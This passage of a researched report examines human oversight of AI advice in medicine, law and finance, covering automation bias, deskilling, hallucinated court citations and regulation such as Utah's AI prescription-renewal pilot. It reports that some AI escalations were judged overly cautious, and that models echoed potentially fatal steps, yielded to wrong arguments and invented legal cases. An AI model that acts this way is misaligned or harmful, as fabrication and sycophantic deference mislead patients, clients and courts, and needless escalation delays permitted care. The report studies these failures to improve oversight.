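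Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. In one that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These AI errors were omissions, much as an LLM can leave a necessary test out of its advice. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations also reduced accuracy below the unassisted level.

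Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez cautions that 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than with real systems, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists follow bad advice in practice.

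The bias may also extend to advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So a second doctor who sees the first doctor's opinion could be misled much like one who sees the AI's.

A warning can help physicians catch an AI's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with nearly the same design as Qazi's, but with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, which gave the other LLMs a good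 chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may make the same one, and the light could be green for a wrong answer.

### How a doctor's opinion changes the AI's answer

A clinician who tells an AI what they suspect before asking for its view can also weaken the check by steering the AI's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this with 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, and many versions differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering.

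Each version first worked from the case alone. It then received the case with either an expert's notes, which listed the right diagnosis among several others, or misleading notes, which left it out. Lopez and colleagues instructed the model to do its own analysis either way. They ran each combination 20 times and counted how often the model's list included the right diagnosis.

Expert notes raised that share by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading notes lowered it by an average of 5.4. The gain came partly from copying, since the expert's notes already contained the right diagnosis. The loss from misleading notes varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

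The misleading notes also included recommended next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 78%, while Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its highest reasoning setting. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little.

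This matters because a doctor may take the AI's answer as independent confirmation. In the hypothetical hospital, a different answer from the AI could expose the clinician's mistake in the 80 cases where only the clinician is wrong. If the AI repeats the mistake, the error becomes shared and nothing alerts anyone to it. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 often repeated the doctors' diagnoses after seeing them.

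A model that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. When a simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up its wrong answer every time, but it also gave up a right answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right answer in only 6% to 7% of runs, but they corrected a wrong one in only about 27%. Reviewers will often fail to persuade such a model to correct its mistakes, so they need the power to overrule it.

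Lopez and colleagues also tested two inexpensive fixes. The first added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the start of the clinician's notes. In the three models tested, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. The second fix ran the model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps repeated by models from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

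### Does using AI wear away the skill to check it?

Reviewers also need to stay good at the work they check, but people can get worse at skills they stop practicing. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such an AI. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

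However, the before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker of Brunel University adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

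The choice of patients may matter too. Of the 1,382 later colonoscopies, 648 were done without AI, and nobody decided at random which patients these would be. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have had fewer adenomas to find in the others.

In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. They argued that this is dangerous only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter. They also suggested that doctors in randomized trials may do worse without AI because they have become used to it, which would make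 the AI look more helpful than it is.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

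| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp were 7% lower after the AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes a drop as large as the 31% in Poland, but not a smaller one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a disagreement between rival research groups probably doesn't explain their different results.

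According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies and found no decline in their performance without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered one center, and its team included developers of the AI.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, without AI than with it. The AI may have drawn their attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones, but the study didn't randomize patients, so it can't establish this. If the letter is right, the usual detection rate could stay high while doctors got worse at finding the most dangerous growths.

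Even losing skill might do less damage than deferring to the AI. Suppose lack of practice made the clinician in the hypothetical hospital fail a fifth more often on every kind of case. The errors that the clinician and the AI share would rise from 15 to 18, so a clinician who reviewed cases independently could catch 57 of the AI's errors instead of 60. Deferring to the AI half the time would cut the number caught from 60 to 30.

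The risk may be larger for doctors who learn their work with AI from the start. Pedersen's inexperienced group had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the study doesn't show what happens to doctors who never learned to search without AI. We also can't infer much about weighing evidence with an LLM from how doctors spot shapes on a colonoscopy screen.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in simulations or on real patients. Practice on real patients could mean missing some polyps today to keep doctors able to find them later. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with the AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it.

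### More output than anyone can read

A skilled, independent reviewer may no longer be either by the end of the day. Among 6,695 physicians in a survey that Amoei and colleagues cite, burnout and fatigue were each associated with reporting a major medical error. AI adds to the problem by producing more material to check.

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, draw on more than 350,000 conversations between an AI coach and people between therapy sessions. At five minutes per conversation, a clinician would need about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work, to read them all. They argue from research on vigilance that having clinicians review every output fails at this scale and may even make care less safe. Instead, they combine preventive design, real-time monitoring and regular evaluation by clinicians. Several of them work for Grow Therapy,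 which benefits if regulators accept less than full review. Their experience also isn't a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

Careful review can also use up the time AI was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians checked AI-drafted reports on 24 patients. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant as good as their own, and found no errors that threatened safety. But their review took as long as before, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. A physician could go faster by trusting the drafts, but would be less likely to notice the rare bad one.

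Even a tireless reviewer can't detect some failures, because they appear only across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, according to Sánchez. Clinicians had been seeing those alerts one at a time, so they could recognize a false one but couldn't work out the miss rate from patients the system hadn't flagged.

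Hospitals need to review many past cases to find such patterns. They could also test their reviewers by adding known errors to the AI's output, as Qazi and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Someone would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient.

### What different kinds of review cost

**The clinician judges first.** Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own answer in every case before they see the AI's. This protects their independence, but it takes as much clinician time as working without AI, plus the time to compare the answers. Some evidence suggests that order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an LLM when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Yet in Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored slightly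 higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Both results make sense if seeing the AI's advice early makes people more likely to follow it, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. A clinic that adopts this design should also avoid showing the clinician's answer to the AI.

**Disagreements go to a second clinician.** Amoei and colleagues also propose this, to avoid automatically siding with either party. In their hypothetical hospital, one party is right and the other wrong in 140 of 1,000 cases, so the second clinician would have to judge about one case in seven. If that clinician is wrong in a share $e$ of these disputes, the number of errors left is

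$$15 + 140\,e$$

This beats the AI's 75 errors only if $e$ is below about 43%. A second clinician who settled two-thirds of the disputes correctly would leave about 62 errors. That is a modest improvement for a design that needs a first opinion on every patient and a second on many. The design would also miss most of the shared errors, because no dispute arises when both parties give the same wrong answer. The proposal has no clinical results yet. The experiment with wrong advice from a supposed human expert is a reason to hide the first two opinions until the second clinician has reached their own.

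**The AI defers selected cases.** Dvijotham and colleagues trained an AI system to recognize when to leave a case to a clinician. This saves the most time, but nobody checks the cases the AI keeps. Suppose an AI that makes 75 errors in 1,000 cases hands over 200 cases, including 50 of those errors, and clinicians make 40 errors on the 200. The total falls to 65 and clinicians read only a fifth of the cases, but no human sees the AI's other 25 errors before they reach a patient. Amoei and colleagues would send reviewers the rare, unusual and urgent cases, as well as cases where the AI's answer changes from run to run. That is safer than relying on the AI's confidence alone, though someone still has to recognize that a case is unusual.

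The strongest evidence for focusing human attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers discovered between screenings, which can mean that the readers missed something, were no more common with AI. The trial shows that a well-chosen reduction in human review can be safe, at least for a narrow task with a clear outcome. But it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and an LLM that gives open-ended advice can be wrong in many more ways.

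**Physicians review the AI's work later.** *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE that interviews patients but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It writes up the history, possible diagnoses and a plan, which a primary care doctor later approves or changes. The doctor doesn't have to conduct the interview, but the patient has to wait for advice. Other companies have tried to shorten the delay. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes. That could be quick enough to correct dangerous headache advice, but only if doctors are on duty whenever patients write.

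Google tested its version with actors playing patients, so the test can't show how many serious errors doctors would catch in a busy clinic. The doctor also starts from the AI's account of the case. If AMIE didn't ask how suddenly a headache began, an alert doctor might notice the gap and contact the patient, but one who reads the proposed diagnosis of migraine first may never think to ask.

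## Do the same limits appear in legal and financial advice?

Law is a good place to test whether the medical findings are general, because a lawyer who files an AI's draft sends it to an opponent who is paid to look for mistakes. A doctor who approves an AI's draft may never learn that it was wrong. Financial advice gets far less scrutiny than legal filings, because no opponent checks a household's pension plan.

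| Error | When it shows | Chance of undoing it | Can the client check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed brain bleed | Within hours or days | Often none | Hardly |
| Invented case in a court filing | Often within weeks | Good, at some cost | Yes, by looking it up |
| Weak legal argument | Perhaps never | Poor | Hardly |
| Wrong tax deduction | At an audit, if there is one | Good, at some cost | Partly, in official guidance |
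| Poor pension investment | After decades, if ever | None for the lost growth | Hardly |

### How an invented case gets into court

In the best-known example, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court challenged them, they handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm \$5,000 in June 2023, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases.

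An LLM writes by continuing patterns, and legal citations follow a very regular pattern of party names, court, year and a few numbers. The model can therefore produce a convincing citation whether or not the case exists. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to check that a case is real is to look it up, as Damien Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

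Looking up a case takes little time, but lawyers don't always do it. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

Involving more lawyers doesn't necessarily prevent errors either. In 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, admitted citing two nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Rowe's *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* reports that the CPS blamed the reviewing lawyer for not properly checking the document. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) adds that junior counsel repeated the cases in a second document, and that nobody noticed them when the court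 considered whether to allow the appeal.

If three readers each caught half of all fake cases independently, the share that got past all of them would be

$$(1-0.5)^3 = 12.5\%$$

But a reader who assumes a colleague has already checked adds almost nothing. In another English case, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the cited cases did not exist, according to The Independent's *UK judge warns of risk to justice*.

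These lawyers mostly seem not to have checked the AI's output at all, unlike the doctors who showed automation bias, who considered the AI's advice but gave it too much weight. Requiring a professional to sign a document therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed it.

Opposing lawyers have a better reason to look for errors because they gain by finding them, and medicine has no equivalent reader. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the other side's lawyer spotted six invented cases in the opening brief. Later filings brought the total to 23 fake citations. We can't tell how many fakes opponents miss.

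### What 2,334 cases can and can't show

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. It mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI made up, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Vaquill, a legal data company, found that only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

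Those 587 entries made up 39% of the 1,492 American cases in the database on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885, or 59%. This may make lawyers look almost as careless as everyone else, but lawyers also file far more documents. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, people representing themselves (not counting prisoners) accounted for 16.8% of civil filings in federal courts in 2025. If the same share applied to all the courts in the database, a filing by someone without a lawyer would be

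$$\frac{0.59/0.168}{0.39/0.832} \approx 7.5$$

times as likely to end up there. The true ratio could be much smaller, since the database also covers state courts, where more people may represent themselves. They may also use AI more than lawyers do. Still, it seems likely that lawyers filter out many fakes before filing.

The number of cases is falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mostly to better AI. But part of the decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. It grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must be older decisions.

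Other evidence also suggests the problem is shrinking. An analysis reported in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* found that the newest models hardly ever make up scientific sources, but it wasn't peer reviewed and didn't test legal citations. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

### Errors that a citation check misses

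A court filing can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports on an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to catch, so the analysis probably undercounts the subtler errors.

The best way to check AI's legal work depends on the type of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its records. The software is a better safeguard than a tired lawyer for this task, but it can't determine whether a case supports the argument, which takes a careful reading.

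The hardest errors to catch are bad decisions about the case. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client didn't need to concede or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Nothing in such a brief is false, so the client would have no reason to suspect a problem. Hicks argues that catching these errors takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. That is plausible, but human lawyers also make bad concessions, and we would need a direct comparison to know whether they make fewer than the models do.

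### Research tools and lawyers on the same questions

Several companies sell legal research tools that retrieve real sources before answering, which should make invented cases rarer. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found in a 2025 paper that leading tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those rates are for products that are now old.

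In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT scored 80% on a legal research test. Lawyers given the same questions scored 71%, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* by the law firm DK Law. The firm argues that the remaining 20% is more dangerous than before because ChatGPT's wrong answers sound so convincing. But the lawyers lost 29%, and their wrong answers can sound convincing too. The scores don't measure how much harm either set of mistakes would have done to clients.

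Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist products. Vaquill found that 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show whether such products are better or worse than ChatGPT, because we don't know how many lawyers use each.

### Why people like AI legal advice

Someone without a lawyer has to judge legal advice alone. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how people in Britain respond to short answers about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 18 questions, and so did three lawyers who specialized in these fields. Participants read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them.

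| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers' when they didn't know who had written it. The difference was no longer significant when they did know, mostly because ratings of the lawyers' advice rose. As with empathy, knowing that a human wrote the advice seems to make up for less appealing wording.

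In a third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell the sources apart. Given one answer from each source, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, so length can't explain the preference as it might in medicine. The AI's answers were also harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

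The experiments can't show which advice was better, because nobody checked whether it was accurate. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the legal height limits needs no permission, whatever its material or color, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and would probably never learn that the advice was wrong.

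Readers who need to ask for advice can't reliably spot that problem. Surveying more of them wouldn't help if they are all responding to the same confident wording.

### Expert-written questions on law and finance

Expert scoring avoids this weakness. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 500 legal and 600 financial questions based on their own work and on what clients ask them. Each question comes with 10 to 30 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points, and an LLM judges which of them an answer meets. The judge agreed with human experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other. An answer's score is roughly

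$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{maximum possible points}}$$

In November 2025, the best scores were 50% in law and 51% in finance. On the hardest half of the questions, they were 37% and 39%. By late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 61.6% on the full set in law, according to Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, and 59.5% in finance, according to Scale Labs' main leaderboard.

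Other companies' models have barely improved in law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.6% and GPT-6 Astra 48.4%, about the same as the much older GPT-5 Pro at 49.9%. Over roughly the same period, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 21.3%. Muse Spark's lead deserves some caution, because the questions are public and in 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, which runs the benchmark.

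A score of 62% means that the advice earned 62% of the available points, not that 38% of it is wrong. Suppose a question about early pension withdrawals has one essential criterion worth 10 points, two important ones worth 6 each and three minor ones worth 2 each, for a maximum of 28. One answer meets the essential criterion, one important and one minor one, and earns 18 points, or 64%. Another meets all six but loses 10 points for a recommendation that would ruin the client, so it also scores 64%, even though the first answer contains no such recommendation.

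The leaderboard also has no score for human professionals. Physicians scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, which uses a similar method, so an AI that scores 60% on PRBench might give more complete answers than a typical lawyer or adviser. The best direct comparison in tax is an older study, described by Schneiders and colleagues, in which OpenAI's models answered tax law questions accurately when they had the right legal texts, but not as well as expert tax lawyers.

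Questions an ordinary saver might ask make up a small part of the test. About 74% of the finance questions are the kind an expert would ask, compared with 53% of the legal ones. Like the participants in the Oxford trial, a saver may leave out an important fact, such as a high-interest debt that should be paid off before investing.

### Bad investment advice can stay hidden for a lifetime

Researchers could give savers AI advice and see how their money does, but the results would take a very long time to become clear. Suppose bad advice costs a saver $\delta$ percentage points of return a year compared with a sensible alternative, and luck makes the yearly difference vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. To distinguish the bad advice from bad luck at the usual 95% level takes about

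$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

years. If the advice costs 1 point and luck varies by 5, that is 100 years. The damage is large long before then. A sum that grows by 5% a year for 30 years ends up about 25% smaller than one that grows by 6%.

A trial with many savers wouldn't solve this if they all got similar advice, since their investments would rise and fall together. Experts can still recognize some bad advice immediately, such as a recommendation to buy a fund with unusually high fees. But the same arithmetic applies to human advisers, so clients can't easily tell from their returns whether their adviser is any good.

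### Which reasons for experts carry over

ChatGPT outscored lawyers on legal research, so the claim that AI's answers aren't good enough is already weak there. The claim is stronger for deciding how to argue a case, although the evidence for that doesn't include a comparison with humans.

Some evidence suggests that people can't turn AI's legal knowledge into results, as in the Oxford trial. The share of federal civil filings from people without a lawyer rose from about 11% in 2005–2022 to 16.8% in 2025, but Law360 Pulse reports no matching rise in courtroom success. The researchers can't be sure that AI caused the extra filings, and some of the people who filed might otherwise have had no hearing.

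Hidden errors are a reason to keep using lawyers for arguments and strategy, but software is better than lawyers at catching invented cases. Accountability is the limit that carries over most clearly. In the English case with 18 fake citations, the client said he was responsible, but the judges still referred the solicitor to his regulator. New York's state judges, by contrast, haven't imposed big fines on non-lawyers for similar mistakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

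In finance, PRBench can't show whether AI's answers are worse than a professional's, because it has no human score for comparison. It also can't show whether savers would get good advice from a chatbot, because professionals wrote the questions. The claim about hidden errors applies more strongly in finance than in law, but it supports independent checks on all advice, including advice from humans. Accountability is harder to achieve than in court, because a saver may not discover a bad pension decision until the adviser has retired, while a judge can fine a lawyer within months of a fake citation.

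## What do regulators require, and how is AI being given more independence?

A judge can punish a lawyer for a fake citation because a particular person signed the filing. The argument from responsibility is that every high-stakes decision should have a person who can be held responsible for it. When a doctor renews a prescription, the patient can ask why, a licensing board can discipline the doctor, and a court can order compensation. Knowing this gives the doctor a reason to be careful. An LLM faces no such consequences, and the reasons it gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

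A company could answer for the decision instead of a doctor, since it can also explain its records, lose its permission to operate and pay damages. But licensing boards and malpractice insurance already exist for doctors, while states have only started to build the equivalent for AI.

### When the human only takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the responsible human may have little control over what happens. In a 2019 paper she called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police said she had been watching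 a show on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But her job also required her to stay alert through hours when almost nothing happened, and a few seconds of inattention could lead to a death.

A doctor who approves AI prescriptions could end up in a similar position. Spending two minutes on each of 5,000 renewals a month would take 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. A doctor with one afternoon a week for this could sign them all but wouldn't have time to read them, and would still be the named prescriber if one harmed a patient.

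In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

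The experiments with planted errors support Green's doubts about reviewers. It is harder to show that oversight rules help bad systems spread, because we would need to know which systems regulators would have rejected without the rules.

### A human who decides, or one who can step in

Some rules require a human to make the decision, while others only require that a human be able to intervene. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is mostly of the second kind. It covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and AI that triages emergency patients. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

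But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The main exception is AI that uses biometric data, such as people's faces, to identify them at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The original deadlines were August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

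The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks a different question, which is whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning. Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
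- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, not a patient, in making decisions.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because a clinician has no time to review its reasons. Otherwise, the condition is about whether a clinician could review them, so the software may still be exempt even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without doing so.

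State laws are often stricter. About 40 US states have passed laws on how far health care providers can use AI in clinical care, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025. A licensed professional there can use AI for paperwork, but AI can't talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment plans without the professional's review and approval. Utah was less strict that year, mainly requiring mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The unsafe replies that Moore and colleagues found are a reason for a strict rule, though Illinois's ban would also keep out a chatbot that had proved safe.

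Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed professional has to make that decision, but AI can still approve care by itself. This makes sense for insurers, because mistakenly denying care can harm the patient, whereas an approval made in error mostly costs the insurer money.

| Rule | What a human has to do |
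|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk AI | Be able to override or stop it |
| EU, biometric identification at a distance | Confirm each match, with a second person |
| FDA exemption for clinical software | Be able to review the basis for a recommendation |
| Illinois, therapy | Conduct the therapy and approve any AI treatment plan |
| California, insurers | Decide every denial based on medical necessity |

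### How Utah let an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make the decision. In 2024 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend specific state rules while a company tests a product, known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions.

To renew a prescription through Doctronic, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, and its AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes complicated cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist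 can also ask for a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the price at \$4 per renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

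Two press reports describe the phases in ways that contradict the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The approved list has at least nine classes, so that would be at least 2,250 prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The state can amend the agreement in writing, but in April 2026 officials still said that in phase two a physician would review each prescription soon after it was issued.

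Like California's insurers, Doctronic would eventually send refusals to a human and let most approvals through without human review. But in Doctronic's case, an approval may be more dangerous than a refusal.

### What the first five months showed

Utah published the first five months of results in May 2026. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The 69% is a share of cases, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* makes clear, though Fierce Healthcare mistakenly reports it as a share of physicians.

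Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals, and a physician would immediately accept about 66 of them. The AI would escalate 28 requests, about nine of them unnecessarily. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy welcomed this caution in a new system.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected. An objection could therefore disappear, but nobody looked again at a renewal that the first physician had wrongly approved. Suppose each physician independently spots a bad renewal with probability $q$. The chance that it still counts as bad after both reviews is

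$$q^2$$

If $q$ is 70%, the first review flags 70% of bad renewals, but only 49% still count as bad after the second review. The AI's true figure is probably above 91%, since some objections were mistaken, but it may be below 97%.

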